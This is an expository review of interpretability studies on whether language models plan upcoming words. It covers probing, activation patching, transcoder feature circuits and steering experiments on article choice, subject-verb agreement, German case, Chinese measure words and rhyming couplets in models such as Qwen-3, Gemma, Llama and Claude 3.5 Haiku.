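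Under the probability theory, we would expect hidden states to contain traces of unused continuations. The correct probability of *dem* is an average over all the verbs that may follow, so a model that estimates it well may represent several of them. But *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a hidden state can reveal valid alternatives even if the model has not worked out both paths. The state may only represent the connections listed in the prompt, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself.

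### Reading a whole answer from the prompt

A model may also represent general features of its answer without the exact words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small non-linear probes on the hidden states of a prompt, before the model had written anything. They tried to predict six features of the answer:

- its length
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
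- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option that the model would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would judge a statement correctly

In the animal test, the model received the first sentence of a children's story and had to add a sentence with a new animal. For example, after a sentence about a car named Dependable, one model introduced a chatty parrot. In models with seven or eight billion parameters, the probes did better than chance on all six features, even when trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another. The probes also predicted the length of an answer far better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

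Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their answer as soon as they have processed the prompt. *ParaScopes* (2025) similarly defines a model as planning at a given scale if researchers can decode information about text at that scale before the model writes it. Its decoders recovered about as much information about an upcoming paragraph as one could infer from five or more of its tokens.

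A simpler explanation for some of these results is that the probe detects cues in the existing text that help predict what comes later. Xu and colleagues could also predict the length of a model's reasoning on the digit-counting task, but that length depends on how many digits the prompt contains. They predicted length poorly on a task where it depended on the solution. Similarly, a story that begins at a pond is more likely to feature a duck than a lion, so a probe could predict the duck by detecting the pond.

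Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, controlled for this by giving additional predictors only the text. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. At the end of each event, a probe predicted whether the next event would be a change within a character, between characters, in the world around them, or more than one of these. The text-only predictors received the story up to the same point, encoded as a vector by a separate model.

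For at least the next four events, the probes predicted better than a baseline that used only how common each kind of event was. But they beat both main text-only predictors only for the next event, and had no clear advantage over the text for later ones. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a probe can show at most that the model has made some of the text's implications easier to read.

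### Information that the model does not use

Hanna and Ameisen object to treating whatever a probe can read from a hidden state as a plan. They give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the model needs no plan, since each number follows from the one before. Probes can also pick up information that has no effect on the output. A hidden state may contain a word's meaning because attention copied it from an earlier position, even if no later step uses it there.

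To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it, most commonly by *activation patching*. They run the model on one prompt and store its hidden states. They then run it on a second prompt and, at a chosen position and layer, replace the hidden state with the one from the first run. If the output shifts toward the first prompt's output, the inserted state contains something that affects the output.

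Hanna and Ameisen applied this to the animal test. They first repeated the probing with stories that introduced one of the four most common animals. In Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. F1 combines the share of the probe's guesses that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and random guessing among four animals would score about 0.25. Some Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, while others stayed below 0.5.

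They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and replaced the hidden states at the first prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the other prompt. If the choice of animal depended on that position, the model should have introduced the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the original animal still appeared in more than 70%.

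The probe could predict the likely animal from the last token's hidden states, but changing those states rarely changed the animal the model wrote. The model may still have represented an animal somewhere, because the rest of the prompt, including the story's first sentence, was unchanged, and the model could still attend to it when it reached the animal. Llama-3 8B also responded to the replacement more often than the other models.

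Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the task even requires a plan. One story continued with "a small, curious fox", and the words before "fox" would suit many other animals, so the model could postpone the choice until the last word. In German, a fox is *ein kleiner, neugieriger Fuchs* and a cat is *eine kleine, neugierige Katze*, so the model would have to settle at least the noun's gender three words earlier, when it writes the article.

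Other experiments have also found that information readable from a model's hidden states can have little effect on what the model writes. Jung and colleagues used a probe to find a direction in the hidden states associated with changes between characters. Adding this direction at high strengths while OLMo wrote stories made such changes more common, and subtracting it made them rarer. In a smaller trial with Gemma, the same method gave no comparable control, although predictions from Gemma's hidden states had been the most accurate of all. Ma and Rui report a similar result for rhymes. Most models they tested contained a readable signal at the end of a line, but it had almost no effect on the next line.

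Moving a hidden state into an unrelated prompt gives weaker evidence of how a model does the original task than patching the state within that task. Pal and colleagues moved the hidden state from "in" to an unrelated prompt, and GPT-J wrote "New York City", which shows that GPT-J can use what the state contains. In the original prompt, however, GPT-J can attend to "Madison Square Garden" again when it writes "York", so it may not need the information stored at "in".

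Patching needs similar care with German articles. Suppose one text makes *hilft* likely and another makes *sieht* likely, and both continue with *dass sie*. If researchers replaced the first text's hidden states at *sie* with the second's in every layer, the article probabilities would switch to the second's too. This would happen whether or not the model had represented a verb, because the last layer at *sie* directly determines the probabilities of *dem* and *den*. To show that the expected verb influences the article, researchers would have to find the part of the hidden states that represents *hilft*, change only that part, and check whether *dem* becomes less likely.

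## Does an upcoming word decide the word before it?

Hanna and Ameisen tested the English article with a kind of experiment that has not yet been done for German. They located the part of a model's internal activity that represents a noun the model has not yet written, changed that part, and measured whether the model still chose correctly between "a" and "an". In the larger models they tested, the expected noun influences the article before it. The experiment also worked for "is" and "are", but it worked about half the time at best for Chinese measure words and failed for the Spanish articles *el* and *la*.

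### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word has two effects. In *forward planning*, the representation causes the model to write that word, and not just as the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that suit the later one.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model was planning forward. It was planning backward only if the representation also helped to produce "is". That is unlikely, since "is" would follow whatever the capital was called. But in "an accountant", "an" is correct only because of the noun after it, so the article can reveal backward planning.

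This standard is stricter than requiring a successful probe. Other researchers use similar definitions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires an internal component that encodes the later word and influences the words before it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call a plan successful if it affects the later word and the preceding words make that word more likely.

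None of these definitions requires the model to have settled on one word. Suppose a model gives "accountant" a probability of 0.6 as the upcoming noun and "bookkeeper" 0.4, and each prediction raises the probability of the article that fits it. This model could meet both conditions just by computing the weighted average that gives an early form its correct probability.

### How to find a word inside a model

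The individual numbers inside the small neural network of each layer are often hard to interpret, because many of them respond to more than one concept. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used *transcoders*, which are additional networks that imitate these small networks in a more readable form. From the input $\mathbf{h}$ of the small network, a transcoder computes a long list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, and from that list it reconstructs the output:

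$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ turns negative values into zero, and training sets $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. In the transcoders for Qwen-3, the family of models in this study, the list has 163,840 entries per layer. Each entry is a *transcoder feature*, and ideally it is active for only one concept. Training adjusts the transcoder to match the original output while keeping most entries at zero, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

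Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose scores it raises. If those texts and tokens mostly involve accountants, they call it an "accountant" feature. A transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so it can miss things the model represents.

A *feature circuit* is a map of how features influence one another and the next token. To draw one for a given prompt, Hanna and Ameisen replace the small networks with the transcoders and add a correction for the transcoders' errors. They also hold fixed how strongly each position attends to every other. A feature's direct effect on any later feature is then proportional to its own activation, and they can calculate it exactly. The map leaves out any effect a feature has on what the model attends to.

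The researchers use the map to find features that may matter, then test them by changing their values while the model runs. They either set a feature to zero (*ablation*) or multiply it (*amplification*). They then add $W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z})$ to the layer's output, where $\mathbf{z}'$ is the altered list, and let the model continue.

### From "accountant" to "an"

One prompt reads "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence is there to show the model that an article and a noun should follow. The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters continues with "an", and its circuit at the final "is" explains how:

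1. The description activates features for "accountant".
2. These activate features that raise the score of the word itself or of its beginning, "acc".
3. Through these, the noun activates features that raise the score of "an".
4. "An" becomes the most probable token, and the model writes it.

The features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article. The same features respond to the word in ordinary text, so the model has no separate representation for a planned "accountant".

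*We found an neuron in GPT-2* had earlier identified the end of this chain in a much older model. Its prompt, about someone who picks a pear from a pear tree and then climbs an apple tree, ends with "and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64% as the next word. When the apple tree was replaced with a lemon tree, the model favored "a". Copying the value of a single neuron from the apple version into the lemon version restored half of the difference between the two articles' scores. This neuron pushes directly toward "an", but the paper did not work out how the expectation of "apple" activates it. The Qwen-3 circuits show that connection.

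### Which models choose the right form?

The test of "a" and "an" has 458 descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of objects. "An" is needed for 22 of the professions and 83 of the objects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the descriptions, and Hanna and Ameisen filtered and corrected them. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen report *recall* for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of cases requiring "an" in which the model predicted it.

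One similar test uses small subtraction problems such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Another uses Spanish descriptions such as *El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es* ("the sea animal with eight tentacles is"), which should continue with *el pulpo* ("the octopus"). The table gives the results for Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

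| Test | Examples | Recall of the more common form | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | "a": above 0.8 at every size | "an": zero at the two smallest sizes, then rising, above 0.8 only at 14 billion |
| are / is | 360 | "are": high at every size | "is": poor below 8 billion, perfect from 8 billion |
| el / la | 411 | *el*: high, but perfect at no size | *la*: rises with size, never above 0.6 |

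A model can get a low score for "an" even when its prediction takes the coming noun into account. Someone who handles financial records could be a bookkeeper as well as an accountant. If a model gives "bookkeeper" a probability of 0.55 and "accountant" 0.45, "a" is the correct top prediction. When the researchers supplied "an", models above 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time. But "an" rules out "bookkeeper", so this result does not show which noun the models were predicting beforehand.

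The same problem affects a count in the GPT-2 investigation. In a sample of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times, but GPT-2 Large made it the top prediction only 1,500 times. The post calls this systematic underprediction, though "a" may rightly have been the more probable article in many of those places.

The subtraction problems avoid this ambiguity because only one number is correct. When the researchers supplied the right verb, models of every size wrote the right number. But when the small models had to choose the verb themselves, they produced sentences like "there are 1 dog". They can do the subtraction, but its result does not affect the verb, perhaps because they subtract only when they reach the number. This is the study's clearest evidence that lookahead is a separate ability, which a model can lack even when it can work out the later word.

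All these models had been trained further to act as assistants. The base versions, from before that training, did slightly better on "an", but none reached high recall on "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article test resembles ordinary text, while the later training emphasizes mathematics.

### Switching the noun off and on

To test whether the noun's features cause the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen first needed to find those features automatically. They selected a feature if it was active at "is" and either raised the score of the intended noun or its beginning, or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

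They then set these features to zero in cases a model got right and multiplied them by five in cases it got wrong.

| Intervention | Where "an" is correct | Where "a" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Noun features set to zero | "an" becomes less probable | almost no change |
| Noun features multiplied by five | "an" becomes much more probable | almost no change |

A control experiment repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them did not help. The improvement therefore depends on amplifying the right features.

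The difference between the two columns fits the idea that "a" is the default. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that without any information about the noun, a model gives "a" a score of 2 and "an" a score of 0. If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "an" a probability of 0.12. If the noun's features then add 3 to the score of whichever article fits, the probability of "an" before "accountant" rises from 0.12 to 0.73, while that of "a" before "biologist" rises only from 0.88 to 0.99. Removing the features would switch the choice to "a" before "accountant" but barely change the probability of "a" before "biologist", although they add the same amount to the score in both cases. So the noun may still contribute to the choice of "a", even if removing its features has little effect.

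Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed to write "an" on their own. These models had far fewer active noun features when they failed than when they succeeded. The connection from noun to article therefore seems to exist already, and the models fail at least partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough in time. The two smallest models seldom had any active noun features.

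The results for "is" and "are" were similar. Features for the number 1 activated features that make "is" more likely, and changing them affected only the cases where "is" was correct. Features for larger numbers were rarer, possibly because models represent small numbers in a special way or because the transcoders missed the others.

In Spanish, neither intervention had much effect, mainly because the researchers found few features for the expected noun. Some of the features they did find respond to the English word. An "octopus" feature like this can't determine the article by itself, because English nouns have no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect the cause is Qwen-3's weaker ability in languages other than English and Chinese.

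The researchers measured how these interventions affected the article, but not the noun after it. In a separate test, they amplified such features while models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the corresponding noun even though the stories had not called for it, which is evidence that such features can also produce the noun.

### Chinese measure words

Chinese is a useful comparison because Qwen-3 handles it well and because choosing among many measure words is harder than choosing between two articles. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten prompts, each requiring a different measure word. One translates as "In the pond swam four" and should continue with 条鱼, the measure word for fish followed by "fish". Another translates as "In the forest grew 1,000" and should continue with 棵树, the measure word for trees followed by "trees".

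The circuits again contained features for the expected noun, such as "bird" or "painting". Features that make measure words in general more likely were common, but features for one particular measure word were often missing.

The researchers then weakened the noun features of one prompt and strengthened those of another, for example replacing fish with trees. This swap succeeded if the model wrote the measure word it had originally written for the other prompt. The success rate rose with model size, from 20% to 52.2%. Ten prompts give 90 swaps, so the best result corresponds to 47 successes.

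This figure measures how often a swap changed the measure word as intended, not how often the models chose a correct one. The researchers had picked prompts on which at least the larger models gave the expected answer. With so few prompts, the percentages are rough. Still, an intended change among ten alternatives is hard to explain by chance, and the result shows that a noun can influence an earlier word's form in a language other than English.

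### Evidence from other models

All the transcoder results come from one family of models. Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions that suggest one of two answers, such as "an eye" or "a heart". For each pair, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the questions about hearts and subtracted the average for the questions about eyes. In a technique called *steering*, adding 1.5 times this difference at the end of a new question about eyes should push the model toward "heart".

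In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more frequent and shifted the articles to match. Steering was applied at a single position in the question, before the model started its answer. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering often failed to replace that noun, probably because other positions still contained the original information. The method is also less specific than a transcoder. Questions about eyes and hearts differ in many ways, so the added vector may contain information about the article as well as the noun.

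Kim and Lee tested whether the vectors that represent individual tokens encode a noun's first sound, which decides whether the article before it is "a" or "an". They trained a classifier on these vectors, using only words whose spelling matches their first sound, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It was right on all 41 exceptions for a Llama model, 39 of 41 for a Qwen model and 49 of 50 for a Gemma model. A single direction in the vector space was enough to separate words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound.

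To test whether models use this information early, Kim and Lee estimated the corresponding direction in the hidden state just before the article. Shifting the hidden state along this direction reversed the choice between "a" and "an" in about 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The figure was 86% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The method also reversed 75% of choices between French *l'* and *le* or *la*, and 66% of choices between Italian *un* and *uno*, all of which depend on the sound that follows.

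These high rates call for caution because the researchers kept only cases in which the model's top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct. The effect was also strongest in the last layers, just before the model produces the article. Since "an" predicts a vowel, the estimated direction may partly represent the choice of article rather than the sound of an expected noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation.

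Their three main models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters, but they predicted "an" correctly in enough Wikipedia sentences for the experiment. Hanna and Ameisen's threshold of 14 billion parameters is therefore specific to the models and prompts they tested, and smaller models can predict "an" correctly in easier contexts.

### Could something simpler explain it?

The accountant features might directly make "an" more probable, because their output resembles the vector for that token. Together with another mechanism that makes both articles more probable, this would be enough to produce "an" without a separate step from noun to article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all other features, so that only direct effects remained. Zeroing the noun features then did much less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the right article as often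 as it raised it. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

Results from the children's stories support the same conclusion, since amplifying noun features often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This evidence is weaker because a noun in a story can just as well follow "the" or an adjective. In Chinese, direct effects were about half as large as the full effects. The researchers suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features directly make the measure words more likely.

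Another possibility is that the model has stored "an accountant" as a single expression, like a long word, and writes "an" as the start of it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", which gave similar results.

Kim and Lee provide a stronger argument, based on a classic test in which children form the plural of an invented word such as "wug". They created 500 artificial tokens by sampling vectors that resemble those of real words, and varied only the part that encodes the first sound. Each token appeared in a Chinese sentence, which the models had to translate into English, starting with "I saw". As the sound changed from consonant to vowel, the models switched from "a" to "an". The models can't have memorized which article goes with each token, because the tokens never occurred in training. However, the invented noun was already in the prompt,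 so the test shows that models apply a general rule, but not that they can anticipate a noun.

It is unclear whether the models had chosen one noun. The descriptions were meant to make a single noun very likely, so choosing that noun and taking a weighted average over several nouns would lead to nearly the same article probabilities. To tell these apart, researchers would need a prompt that makes two or three nouns equally likely. If the model averages, features for all of them should be active at once, and removing one noun's features should shift the article's probability by that noun's share.

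### After a wrong article or verb

Hanna and Ameisen also forced models to continue from the wrong form, such as "Someone who handles financial records is a", or "Now there are" when only one dog remains. The model can then keep the intended word and break the agreement, or choose another word that fits.

| Given form | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Right article | intended noun fairly often | intended noun more than 80% of the time |
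| Wrong article | intended noun less often | intended noun 30% to 40% of the time at best |
| Right verb | right number | right number |
| Wrong verb | right number almost always | right number much less often |

After the wrong article, even the best models usually dropped the intended noun, but in a substantial minority of cases they kept it and wrote something like "a accountant". After the wrong verb, the small models almost always kept the right number. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed it. After "there is", they tended to write "1" even when more than one animal was left, which kept the sentence grammatical but made the arithmetic wrong.

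Hanna and Ameisen interpret an unchanged noun as a sign of a strong plan. But the description is still in the context, so a model could also work out "accountant" from scratch after the article. Nor does a changed word show that the model had no plan. In the earlier example with four German verbs, *hilft* had a probability of zero after *den*, and a model that has learned the rule should switch from it to a verb that takes the accusative.

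Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters reacted differently to questions of the same kind, such as how many keys are left if someone had 7 and lost 4. When they added "is" after "Now there", the model never went on to write "1". They used this result to interpret an experiment in which they steered the model from the answer 3 toward the answer 1. For the keys question, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Since adding "is" alone never led to "1", the steering must have affected the number itself and not only the verb.

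That result was atypical. Across all questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. So the verb can change without the number, as we would expect if the model represents them partly separately. The test set had only ten questions for each answer, so these percentages may depend heavily on individual questions.

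### From "an" to *dem*

The English circuits suggest how a model could choose the article in *dass sie dem Mann hilft* ("that she helps the man"). Features for *helfen* would become active at *sie* and activate features for the dative, which would make *dem* more likely. This would require no new kind of mechanism, and the Chinese results show that the model can choose among more than two early forms. But German case differs from the English article in several ways that make the English result hard to apply to German.

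*Dem* is farther from its verb than "an" is from "accountant", which directly follows it. The noun *Mann* and possibly many other phrases come between *dem* and the verb. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning over longer stretches when the same models wrote rhyming couplets. However, the model does not need to represent *hilft* throughout the clause, because *dem* itself narrows down which verb can come at the end.

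The verb is also less predictable than the nouns in these tests. The speakers in Levy and Keller's study seldom supplied the original verb, even after a dative. A model at *sie* would probably have several verbs weakly active instead of one strongly active, though together they may be enough to determine the grammatical case.

A harder problem is that verbs with similar meanings can take different cases, as *helfen* ("help", dative) and *unterstützen* ("support", accusative) do. If a model represents the coming verb only as the general idea of helping, as the English-like features in the Spanish test suggest, it lacks the information to choose between *dem* and *den*. Choosing between *haben* and *sein* should be easier, because expecting that someone will travel somewhere already favors *ist* over *hat*.

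The German article must also combine the case the verb requires with the noun's gender, while "an" depends only on the first sound of the next word. If models partly memorize articles as individual words, as Drechsel and colleagues concluded, a German circuit might produce *dem* directly, without separate features for the dative.

Finally, the effect may be visible for only one of the two cases. In English, the noun's features mattered most when the model had to depart from its default. If *den* is the default in a given context, removing the features for *helfen* should make *dem* less likely, while removing those for *sehen* ("to see") might hardly affect *den*. A German experiment would therefore have to focus on datives. It could replace the features for *helfen* with those for *unterstützen*, which would change the required case but barely change the meaning.

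## How far ahead do models plan when they write rhymes?

The article "an" comes right before the word that requires it, so the article experiments test lookahead over a single word. Rhyming couplets test it over a whole line. The second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and the rest of the line has to lead up to that word. A writer who doesn't think about the ending until reaching it may find that no rhyming word makes sense there.

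A model could plan a rhyming line, using a representation of the rhyme word to shape the line from the start. It could also *improvise*, writing the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a suitable word only at the end.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the topic only at the last position to produce "rabbit".

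They used a cross-layer transcoder, a type of transcoder whose features can contribute to the output of several layers instead of just one. This one had 30 million features. The circuit for "rabbit" had three main steps:

1. The end of the first line activates features for the sound of the rhyme.
2. At the line break, these activate features for words with that sound, such as "rabbit" and "habit".
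3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that make the model write the word.

Two candidate endings were active at once, so the model had not chosen one before it began the line. We would expect this from a model that weighs several possible continuations, as in the earlier example with four German verbs.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote lines that ended with the other candidate, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The word "like" also disappeared. In the original circuit, the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable. This is backward planning, because a representation of "rabbit" helps produce a word that comes three places before "rabbit".

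In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this separately at each position in the prompt, and it changed the last word only at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", its original line ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it ended in "the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", but the model wrote a line that suited each one.

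These experiments show that Haiku can prepare a line for its last word, but not how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have missed some features. The researchers also describe their examples as selected successes, since their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

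Some studies of other models report planning at every size, while others find none. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if we separate three questions: whether the model uses the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, whether it copies that sound to the line break before starting the second line, and whether the upcoming rhyme word affects the words before it. A model that improvises also has to use the rhyme sound, so only an effect on the earlier words is direct evidence of backward planning.

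### Does the model use the rhyme sound?

Maar and colleagues tested rhymes in the same 23 models as in their experiment on articles. They had 105 first lines written for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night" or with "king". As with the questions about eyes and hearts, they computed steering vectors, using the last words of 85 lines per family. They applied these vectors at the last word of each of the remaining 20 lines and had the model write a second line 50 times for each.

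Steering changed the rhyme in every model, from 1 billion parameters up. Except for two models that rhymed poorly to begin with, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct one without steering.

Ma and Rui used activation patching on 14 models, with five pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, a woman felt a sudden sense of either "fright" or "fear", and the second line began "and hoped that". The researchers replaced the hidden states at one position of the "fright" version with those from the "fear" version. In a successful case, the model continued with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the model produced the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the hidden states in every layer. Each figure is based on 100 attempts, and "B" stands for billion parameters.

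| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Except in the smallest Qwen-3 models, replacing the last word's hidden states often changed the rhyme.

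Hanna and Ameisen obtained a similar result with transcoder features in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. At the end of each line, they reversed the sign of the features for its rhyme sound and tripled their strength, then added features for another couplet's sound at seven times their normal strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Even the 14-billion model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering, so this is a substantial effect. When a shared vowel counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page", steering succeeded in up to 60% of cases.

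The experiments by Maar and colleagues show that models use the sound of the first line, but they don't show when the models start preparing for the rhyme. Changing the hidden states at the last word of the first line has much the same effect as changing the word itself. A model that improvised the second line and looked back at the first only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way. Maar and colleagues nevertheless see their results as evidence that even the smallest models plan.

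### Does it copy the sound to the line break?

The line break is the last position before the second line, so a model that gathers the rhyme information there has begun preparing the rhyme before writing the line. In Ma and Rui's experiment, replacing the hidden states at the line break had a large effect only in Gemma 3 27B.

They also replaced the hidden states one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line had a strong effect in the early layers, but this effect dropped sharply around layer 30. The effect of replacing the state at the line break rose at the same point and peaked at layer 33, where it produced the other rhyme in 63% of cases. By then the model had copied the rhyme information to the line break, so changing it at the last word made little difference. The peak is a rough estimate, because success ranged from 40% to 90% across the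 five pairs of prompts.

The copying depends on a few attention heads, the separate units within a layer that move information between positions. Ma and Rui looked for heads at the line break that attended strongly to the last word of the first line. They tested them in two steps:

1. They ran the "fright" prompt with only the last word's hidden states replaced, and recorded what these heads wrote at the line break.
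2. They ran the unchanged "fright" prompt again, but inserted the recorded outputs at the line break.

Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to produce the other rhyme in 57% of cases. That is 90% of the effect of replacing the entire hidden state at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active on such words and on the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not on the line break after the second line, where no rhyme has to follow. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks.

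Even Gemma 3 27B does not depend only on the copy at the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked its attention to the first line's last word, the line break, or both while it wrote the second line. It still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but not when they blocked both.

The copied information also seems to be more about the rhyme sound than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the line break toward "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, after a line ending in "tight". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering toward a different rhyme. In Haiku, by contrast, the line break contained features for individual words.

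Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3 70B hardly use the line break, even though Ma and Rui's probes could read the rhyme there. The presence of the information therefore does not explain which models use the line break. Size alone does not explain it either, since Llama 3 70B is much larger than either Gemma model.

### A replication that changed its conclusion

Haiku is a closed model, so other researchers cannot repeat the original experiment on it. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the same approach on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme word. In one that ended with "And found a hidden passage", Jacopin injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. This raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 0.46 at the last position and had practically no effect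 at any other.

The paper first presented this as a replication of the Haiku result. But the rhyme word was the next token at that position, so the model did not need to plan ahead. Jacopin corrected the claim in a note added in July 2026, noting that changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme in these models.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that both the chosen features and random ones had their strongest effects at the last position, though the random features' effects were much weaker. A large effect there may therefore show only where the output is easiest to change, rather than where the model chooses its rhyme.

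Jacopin then had three small models write the entire last line, and injected a word at the line break before it. The models wrote 8,640 lines in total, with and without an injected word. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still had the rhyme the poem required. In Haiku, injecting a word at the same point had changed the end of the line.

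The way each study selected features may explain this difference. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a rhyme word to find the features that had led to it. Jacopin had no such tool for these models and selected features by the words they directly make more probable. Such features may promote a word only as the next token, so the test could miss a plan that the model represents in another way.

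Jacopin also ran an experiment without features, using pairs of poems that were identical until the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. After Jacopin replaced one poem's complete hidden state at the line break with the other's, the other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Chance could explain this difference, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4%. The two poems' hidden states differed, so Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at the line break contains some information about the preceding word, but the model does not use it to choose the rhyme.

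Jacopin does not treat these results as refuting the Haiku study, because Haiku is probably far larger. The results fit Ma and Rui's finding that the line break had little or no effect in the small models.

### Does the rhyme affect the words before it?

Hanna and Ameisen found circuits in the larger Qwen-3 models that suggest these models retrieve the rhyme sound late. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the model ended the second line with "where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, from which the model copied the rhyme sound. Features representing that sound stayed active until they helped produce "laid".

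A new rhyme sound introduced halfway through a line could still affect the remaining words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen compared the second lines that a model wrote with and without steering toward a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the model supply it again. If steering had led the model to prepare for the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to complete the steered lines with that rhyme than the unsteered ones.

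Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the old ones had. While the researchers kept steering toward the new rhyme, the model produced it about as often after the original line as after the steered one. When they stopped steering, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time after the steered line. The best of these models normally rhymes about that often, so the steered words did little to prevent the original rhyme.

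Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line as well as the last word, so that only the rest of the second line could indicate the rhyme. For example, a model might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with no other context. In all 23 models, words from the original rhyme family appeared more often than by chance. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, that rhyme reappeared at a similar rate.

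The two results are compatible. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still look back at the first line, a strong cue that may have hidden a weak influence from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed that cue, which made their test more sensitive.

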